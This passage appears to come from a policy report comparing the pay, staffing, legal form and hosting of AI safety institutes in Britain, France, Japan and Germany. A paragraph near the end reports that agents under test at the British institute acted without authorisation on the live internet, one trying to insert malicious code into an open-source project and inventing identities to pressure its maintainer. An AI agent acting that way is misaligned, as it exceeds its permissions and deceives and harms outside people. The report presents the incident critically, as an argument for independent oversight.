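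Hcéres reports CEA pay rises as percentages but gives no salaries. The CEA's labour costs in 2025 work out at about €105,000 per permanent post. French employers' contributions commonly add around 40% to gross pay, so average gross pay across all ages and jobs is probably no more than €75,000.

OpenAI's pay range is for one post, a safety researcher who would study the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* gives no value for shares. These can be worth a great deal at a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and no public laboratory can offer anything similar.

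A researcher at the bottom of OpenAI's range would take a pay cut of about 35% to join the British institute at its top level, and about 61% to join a Helmholtz centre. Because the yen is weak, AIST's pay looks worse when converted to euros than it does to someone who already lives in Japan. But the London job still pays a new graduate about two and a half times as much as the one in Tsukuba.

### How Britain pays more than its civil service

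The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science department, so its staff would normally earn civil-service salaries, but it pays its technical staff an allowance on top. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer adds a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only, which saves about £20,000 a year for each person at that level compared with paying the full amount as salary.

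Pay has not risen with the market, despite the allowance. An April 2025 advert on Jobijoba offered £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level, the same as in September 2026. The base salary rose by £4,130 in between, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amount. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45% since 2023.

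Other public research jobs in Britain pay less. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post that required eligibility for high-level security clearance. The lowest salary at the AI Security Institute is 26% above the top of that range.

### Few people leave the CEA, but who never applied?

The CEA has had persistent difficulty hiring in AI, computing and cybersecurity. Hcéres attributes this to uncompetitive pay, and found the same problem with occupational doctors. Yet only 1.2% of the CEA's 17,104 permanent staff, about 205 people, resigned in 2023.

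Hcéres attributes the low resignation rate partly to the CEA's careful attention to promotion, which partly makes up for weak starting pay. Young researchers and engineers told the evaluators that they valued their career prospects, their work with senior colleagues and the CEA's help with research grant applications.

All these people had already accepted the CEA's pay. Suppose 50 researchers in France could do a particular AI job, but 45 see the salary and don't apply. If the CEA hired the other five and kept them all for ten years, its resignation rate would be zero, even though the salary had put off 90% of the suitable people.

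The overall rate could also hide a retention problem among AI staff who did join. If the CEA had 300 AI specialists and 10% of them resigned in a year, they would account for only 30 of the 205 resignations. Most CEA employees work in other fields, and a reactor engineer has fewer possible employers than someone who can train language models.

The CEA could learn more by recording how many AI candidates refuse its offers, what they earn instead and how long specialist posts stay empty. Its average recruitment time of under three months is not much help, because quick appointments in other fields can offset a long search for one security expert.

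### Less evidence from Helmholtz and AIST

Neither the Helmholtz centres nor AIST seem to publish resignation rates or vacancy numbers for AI specialists. There are some indirect signs.

In Germany, only Fraunhofer has used the legal exception that allows higher pay, so there is no evidence from the Helmholtz centres of what it could achieve. CISPA was probably still well short of its planned size in 2023. Difficulty in hiring may be one reason, though a new centre also needs buildings and professors before it can take on hundreds of people.

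AIST can fill ordinary research posts, but its AI centre grew mostly through visitors and part-time appointments. This suggests that AIST found these arrangements easier than hiring AI experts full-time. There is no sign that it has paid many of them exceptional salaries.

### What else attracts experts?

*Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that a national AI institute would attract staff mainly through its mission, its ability to act quickly and its technical quality. Bitkom still wants the institute to be able to pay above the public scale. It proposes recruiting an internationally respected technical head first, because good researchers want to work with other good researchers, and releasing funding only as the institute hires such people.

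Access to unreleased models is probably the most distinctive attraction. An OpenAI employee can study OpenAI's next model but not Anthropic's. The AI Security Institute offers its researchers early access to models from several companies, which no university can promise.

But the companies can withdraw this access. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A recruit who took a large pay cut to study new models would want a firmer assurance of access.

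Access to computing power also affects recruitment. The institute promises its staff "ample compute", whereas AIST has had to turn users away from its ABCI supercomputer. Reserving computers for testers would probably help recruitment more than a small pay rise.

Freedom to publish is a strength of the three research bodies, especially the Helmholtz centres. The AI Security Institute also offers opportunities to publish and the freedom to choose research without pressure to produce a product. But its staff must sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 newspaper column in Mint. For an academic, the value of the job may depend on how often those agreements prevent publication.

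The CEA's best offer is a permanent career. The British institute seems to expect shorter stays. It asked recruits for one cyber security post to stay for at least 24 months, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing. Some AI researchers may prefer a shorter stay, because two years of testing new models would be valuable experience and they could then return to a company. Someone with children and a mortgage may see a permanent contract as worth several thousand euros a year, but is unlikely to see it as worth €150,000.

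Joint and part-time appointments can bring in people who wouldn't leave their jobs. They suit research better than confidential testing, since someone who also works for an AI company can't credibly judge its models, and its competitors would object to sharing theirs with that person.

Security clearance also limits who can do the work. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But some posts require clearance, which usually depends on at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A recruit from abroad may therefore wait years before doing the most secret work.

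### Britain's recruitment record

The institute began in 2023 and, according to Bitkom, hired researchers from leading AI companies within its first eleven weeks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, personally helped to recruit the first of them.

Bitkom puts the institute's current staff at more than 250. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, puts it at roughly 100. The lower figure may count only technical staff, since Mint reports more than 100 of them. They come from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

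This is better evidence than the CEA's resignation rate because it concerns people with well-paid alternatives, but it leaves out everyone who refused the pay cut. Bitkom also has a reason to emphasise the success, since it wants Germany to copy the British model.

Keeping senior people may be harder. The AI Security Institute's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. In its 2025 *Research Director* advert, the institute offered to consider a salary above the usual maximum of £145,000 for senior technical staff. In October 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest in the post. It may have struggled to fill the job, or the person it hired may have left.

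The work itself can drive people away. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that several of the institute's staff had taken sick leave because of stress. The causes included a heavy testing schedule and worry about how fast the technology was advancing. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

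The mission that attracts people can also wear them out. Higher salaries alone would not help much, but more testers might. The British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That could relieve the pressure if enough of the money goes on staff.

### Is exceptional pay worth the trouble?

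The sums are small compared with the cost of a serious testing body. Bitkom proposes at least €75 million a year for a German institute. If such a body had 60 top specialists and would otherwise pay each of them €100,000, the extra cost before employers' contributions would be:

| Salary for each specialist | Extra cost a year | Share of a €75 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| €167,000, the British maximum | €4.0 million | 5% |
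| €255,000, the bottom of OpenAI's range | €9.3 million | 12% |
| €385,000, the top of OpenAI's range | €17.1 million | 23% |

The first step looks like the best use of money. People who care about the work may accept a third less than a company would pay, as many have in London, but far fewer will accept 60% less. Matching company salaries would cost four times as much, and the body would still have no shares to offer.

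Fairness is a serious objection to the allowance. At the top level of the British institute, a technical expert who receives it earns almost twice as much as a colleague on the same base salary who doesn't. That colleague might be the lawyer who negotiated access to the model. Engineers who keep nuclear sites safe could also reasonably ask why their work is worth less.

The best justification for the allowance is that AI experts are scarce, so it should shrink if they become easier to find. Governments rarely find it easy to cut pay, but the British institute has shown a fairly painless way to reduce an allowance, by holding total pay steady while the base salary rises.

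Resentment over higher pay for AI experts would probably be worse inside a large laboratory than in a small, separate institute. AI staff at the CEA or a Helmholtz centre would work beside physicists and software engineers with similar qualifications, and the CEA's catch-up rises suggest that these colleagues would soon want similar pay. Publishing the criteria for higher pay and the number of people who receive it would help, but would not satisfy everyone.

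Public bodies funded by the same taxpayers can also bid up each other's salaries. In March 2026 Britain's defence ministry advertised for a chief AI officer at up to £185,000, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. That is £40,000 more than the AI Security Institute's usual maximum salary.

Exceptional pay does little to stop people moving between the testing body and the companies it tests. Even on €167,000, a tester could get a rise of more than 50% by taking a job at the bottom of OpenAI's pay range. A tester who has just left OpenAI may still own shares that could lose value after a critical report, and one who hopes to work there next has a reason to be lenient.

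The body would therefore need to require recruits to sell such shares, and it would probably have to pay departing testers during any waiting period before they joined a company they had tested. Six months' pay at the British maximum would cost £72,500 per tester. That is a lot for one departure, but many good candidates would refuse to accept a waiting period without pay.

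## Where did the three governments put their AI safety institutes?

None of the three governments put its AI safety institute in the large research organisation it already had. France's institute links four public bodies, but not the CEA. Japan chose IPA, an information technology agency, and made AIST a partner. Germany started with two federal authorities, BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), and has not decided on a permanent legal form. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Germany and Japan both compare their own institutes with, is a unit inside a ministry.

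| | France | Japan | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | INESIA | AI Safety Institute | DE-AISI, officially AISI Deutschland | AI Security Institute |
| Started | Early 2025 | February 2024 | August 2026 | 2023 |
| Host | Four public bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | IPA | BSI and BNetzA | Science department |
| Own legal personality | No | No | No | No |
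| Staff | Its members' staff | About 30 in late 2025; target about 200 | Not announced | More than 250 |
| Yearly budget | Mainly its members' budgets | Part of IPA's budget | Not announced | £66 million |

None of the four institutes has legal personality, unlike the CEA, AIST and every Helmholtz centre. Governments evidently found it quicker to set up institutes without that status. The German debate is largely about whether an institute can remain without it.

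### France: a network with four members

INESIA's full name is Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. The French government announced it in early 2025, around the time of the international AI summit in Paris. Two offices steer it: the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. It has four members:

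- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the same secretariat;
- Inria, the national institute for digital science;
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which is an EPIC like the CEA;
- PEReN, a small group of state data scientists who analyse digital platforms for ministries and regulators.

The joint tasks of INESIA's four members are to study AI risks to national security, help the authorities that apply AI regulation, and test models' performance and reliability. The French government chose not to create a new legal structure for INESIA, so it can't hire anyone, buy a computer or sign a confidentiality agreement. If a developer lent it an unreleased model, one member would have to sign the contract and the other three would need permission to see the model. The members' staff also work under different rules, since Inria's permanent researchers are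 civil servants and most LNE employees have private-law contracts.

A network suits work that its members can divide up, such as writing test methods. It is less suitable when one team has to test a secret model within a few weeks.

The CEA could still contribute through its joint research programmes with Inria. It also has a link to the coordinators, because the high commissioner for atomic energy now belongs to the same secretariat.

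INESIA's latest partnership is with Germany. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two governments agreed at a Franco-German Council of Ministers that INESIA and DE-AISI would cooperate with both countries' ministries.

### Japan: a small institute inside IPA

Prime minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. Its host, IPA, runs the national examinations for IT engineers and also works on cybersecurity. The first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. About ten ministries and government offices take part in the institute's work, along with research bodies including AIST, RIKEN and NICT.

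At first, the institute mostly published guidance. In 2024 it released one guide on what to evaluate in an AI system and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such guides help Japanese companies check their own products, but ministers can't learn from them what the next American model can do.

In late 2025 the Japanese government decided to quickly double the staff of its AI safety institute from about 30 and to aim for about 200, roughly the size of the British institute. Even with 200 people, it would be less than a tenth the size of AIST's research staff.

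Japan put its AI safety institute in IPA, which isn't covered by two provisions of the 2016 act that seem well suited to frontier AI. The act gave AIST an explicit clause on exceptional pay for world-class researchers, and let its minister order a quick response to a scientific breakthrough. The trade ministry supervises both agencies, so it could have used these provisions by choosing AIST instead.

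### Germany: two authorities share the first phase

Germany was late. In Seoul in May 2024, it endorsed a joint statement that encouraged countries to set up AI safety institutes. Ten months later, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that Germany and Italy were the only signatories missing from the institutes' international network. Both worked at Kira, the non-profit that campaigned for a German institute.

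Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, made the matter urgent in 2026. In one British test, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. The German government at first had no access to Mythos.

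On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the chancellor, decided to create the institute. Pralle and colleagues report that the core team was already working by early August. The interior and digital ministries announced the official start in Berlin on 31 August. BSI handles security (attacks and misuse), while BNetzA, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety (unintended errors).

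This division fits ordinary AI products better than frontier models. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) illustrates safety with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical program that overlooks a tumour. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers doesn't clearly fall under either authority. It looks like a safety failure because nobody may have intended the attack, but the victim needs BSI's help, so the two authorities would have to investigate together.

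The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models for Germany, advise the government, work towards common standards with foreign partners, and pass security findings to business and civil society. The National Security Council's decision seems to have focused mainly on cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals for the institute to also cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and loss of control over AI. They also think it should study some specialised models, such as genome-trained models that could help design a dangerous pathogen.

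The ministries gave no number of posts or budget at the launch and did not answer a question about either, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on a software company's blog. By late October the government had told parliament it would expand the institute, mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reports. The government also confirmed that BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had not tested Mythos itself. The same replies mention up to €250 million for secure AI platforms, but this is a purchasing agreement for the administration, separate from the institute's budget.

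### Why did the large laboratories not become hosts?

The German government has given part of its reason for using existing authorities. A BSI spokesman told reporters that the ministries in charge wanted to move quickly because AI was developing so fast, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. This explains why Germany did not wait to found a new body, but the government has published no reason for passing over Jülich, DLR or CISPA.

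The most likely explanation is that the digital and interior ministries, which led the project, wanted control. The Helmholtz centres answer mainly to the research ministry. A minister can tell BSI to start testing at short notice, whereas a Helmholtz centre has its own directors, a host state with a say in major decisions and a research programme that runs until the end of 2027.

CISPA was the only centre with obvious expertise in attacks on AI, and the investigation into its security began in the same month as the government's decision. Saarland nevertheless campaigned to host the institute in Saarbrücken, where CISPA is based, and offered to pay its rent for a time. Munich, Dresden and Darmstadt had supporters too. The government chose Berlin for the first phase because it wanted the institute close to the ministries, but it has not decided where the institute will be after that.

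France does not seem to have published its reasons for leaving out the CEA, nor Japan its reasons for not choosing AIST as host. In France, Inria was stronger than the CEA in software, LNE already tested AI systems, and ANSSI could handle secret information. A government that wanted quick results therefore had little need to add the CEA as a fifth member.

AIST was a more natural candidate, since it maintains measurement standards, has trained language models and owns a large AI computer. But it depends on companies for part of its income, and police had arrested one of its researchers over a leak six months before Kishida's announcement. Either fact could have counted against it, though there is no public evidence that either did.

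### The case for a federal company

Three German proposals would make the permanent institute a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Fox and Leicht argued for this form in March 2025, preferring it to a conventional authority or a university institute. Bitkom took up the idea in 2026, as did Pralle and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI. Like Fox and Leicht, Pralle and colleagues use SPRIND as their model. A special law lets that agency depart from the ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees.

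Bitkom sets out two steps:

1. The cabinet decides to found the company, which it could do quickly.
2. Parliament passes a law that exempts the company from the ban on better pay and, later, gives it access to classified documents.

Bitkom also wants to recruit the technical head first. Unless parliament acted almost immediately, the company would fill its most important post before it could pay above the federal scale.

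The proposed budgets follow the British one. Fox and Leicht suggested about €60 million a year, the amount they understood Britain to be planning at the time. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Britain's £66 million is about €76 million, almost the same as Bitkom's long-term minimum.

These sums are large compared with what Germany spends on applying the EU's AI Act. A government bill before the Bundestag put BNetzA's direct staff costs for its new specialist tasks at about €3.7 million a year. Bitkom's institute would cost about 20 times as much, although its budget would also cover secure computers.

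Setting up the institute as a company would give the government clear control. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information. Pralle and colleagues rightly present this as democratic accountability, but the same powers would let a minister tell the director to delay an embarrassing report. For the institute to be scientifically independent, the articles of association would have to limit such instructions.

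### An authority or a research centre instead?

The first argument for a public-law authority is that it can have access and powers that a company would have to ask for. BSI, for example, already handles classified information, and Parliament can give an authority official powers, such as the power to demand documents, in the same law that creates it. An authority's funding and posts also appear in the federal budget, where members of parliament can question them.

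A new independent federal authority would take longer to set up because the Basic Law requires an act of parliament to create one, whereas the government could add a unit to BSI immediately. The company also needs a law before it can offer competitive pay, so its speed advantage is smaller than its supporters suggest.

Pay is not a decisive reason to choose a company over an authority either. Parliament could in principle make an exception to the pay rules for an authority's specialists, much as it would for a company's. Pralle and colleagues prefer the company but leave open whether a public-law body could have comparable freedoms. The British institute is part of a ministry and pays its experts an allowance, so public status alone does not rule out higher pay. German governments may find it easier to defend high salaries at a company than at an authority where colleagues are paid on the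 ordinary scale.

Some researchers worry more about adding any new institution. A group from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg developed its own concept for a German institute. Kevin Baum, a member of the group, warned against simply building another centre and fragmenting the field further. An existing laboratory already has computers, a payroll and experts who know each other, so using one would save months of administrative work. That matters when a new model can appear every few weeks.

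But a research centre would bring its own interests. DFKI researchers want the institute to study privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). This work is important, but researchers would also gain funding from it. Bitkom wants to exclude these subjects because other public bodies already cover them. Its members would also benefit if the institute did not study AI's effects on workers and customers. Bitkom is probably right, though, because an institute with a budget of €75 million that tried to cover everything would have few people left to test the models that nobody else in Germany can test.

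The ban on better pay would also apply at a Helmholtz centre, so the strongest argument for a centre applies to the first year or two. After that, its pay rules and seven-year programmes would become a nuisance.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV inspection companies, would rather combine existing expertise from science, industry, supervision and testing. Its members sell tests, so they have an interest in being among those experts. Many of them also know how to turn a scientific method into a repeatable inspection. The institute will need that skill, but it could buy it by contract without giving companies a role in running the institute.

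### Should testers work beside regulators?

BNetzA is now Germany's central authority for enforcing the AI Act, and BSI has enforcement powers over information security. Both agencies also staff the institute, which hopes developers will give it access to unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues see a conflict in this arrangement.

A developer might show DE-AISI a model and explain, in confidence, that one safeguard does not yet work. If BNetzA's market inspectors learned of this, they could ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer. The developer would then face an investigation because it had been candid, and its lawyers would advise it to share nothing next time.

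The government describes the institute as non-regulatory, and *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), on why.berlin, a business website for the capital, calls it a "think and do tank". That may reassure developers a little, but an official could still remember what a colleague in the same building told them. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two authorities, without confidential details about any developer.

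There is some evidence for the objection. The British institute, which has no enforcement powers, got to test Mythos, but BSI, which does have them, did not. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* mentions a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also due to receive access, and ENISA is not a market regulator either. But these are only three cases. Anthropic also has close ties with the American government, and the British institute had years of experience and a good reputation, so Anthropic might have refused BSI even if BSI had no enforcement powers.

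OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, records that the company was campaigning for a German institute. A developer may well prefer a scientific partner to an inspector, so OpenAI's support does not show which arrangement would protect the public better.

Separation can also keep a warning from the authority best placed to act on it. If the testers found that a particular model could attack the software in power stations, BSI would need to know which model it was, but a rule that allowed only general findings would prevent the testers from telling it. Wählisch makes a related criticism of the British institute, which can discover a danger but can't make a company delay a release or improve its safeguards. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority steps in and when the public is told.

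Separating an institute from regulation does not guarantee it access to models either. The British institute regulates nobody, and for three years it had obtained access through developers' goodwill, but Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from it in September 2026.

Legal powers would help with some refusals. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on the European market, require access to evaluate them, and fine developers that refuse. The AI Act gives the Office much less power over models not released in Europe. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so Germany could try to pass its own law on access, but it would struggle to enforce an order against an American company whose unreleased model is on American servers. Its main leverage would be the developer's wish to sell in Germany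 later.

The objection to putting testers beside regulators is therefore convincing for unreleased models, where the testers depend on trust, but it is a poor reason to have no powers at all. The AI Office, or a German authority that takes no part in the testing, could hold the power to demand access and use it only after a developer refuses. The testers would keep ordinary confidences, but would have to report a serious and immediate danger and name the model. Developers would dislike that exception, but they would know about it before they signed.

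### Britain's unit inside a ministry

Britain's institute is part of the science department and has no statute, board of owners or legal personality of its own. This arrangement let it start work without new legislation and lets it brief ministers from inside the department. According to Bitkom, other departments now regularly ask it for help.

The British institute has grown quickly. Fox and Leicht counted more than 100 employees in March 2025, and Bitkom counted more than 250 in 2026, though other counts are lower. By Bitkom's count, its yearly budget of £66 million is at most about £264,000 per person. The highest ordinary salary there is £145,000, so much of the money must pay for things other than salaries. The extra £120 million the British government promised in October equals almost two years of that budget. The institute also has priority access to state computers, which DE-AISI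 does not yet seem to have.

Much of this depended on ministers. A prime minister who was willing to recruit scientists personally could gain access that an ordinary official could not. The next minister can undo this work, because a department can rename, shrink or redirect one of its own units without a vote in parliament. The British government changed the institute's name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025. In the same year the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness.

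Placing an institute inside a ministry also makes it unclear who should investigate the institute's own failures. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. To its credit, the institute discovered the problem, published an account and promised to change its methods. Wählisch wants an independent process for such cases, and he is right, because a ministry that investigates its own unit has an obvious reason to be lenient.

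Germany's two-ministry arrangement may make DE-AISI slightly harder for one minister to redirect, but it also leaves neither minister solely responsible for its success. Bitkom wants the digital ministry to take a clear lead. Under that plan, a federal company would still depend on political support, because parliament would vote on its funding every year and the government would own all its shares.
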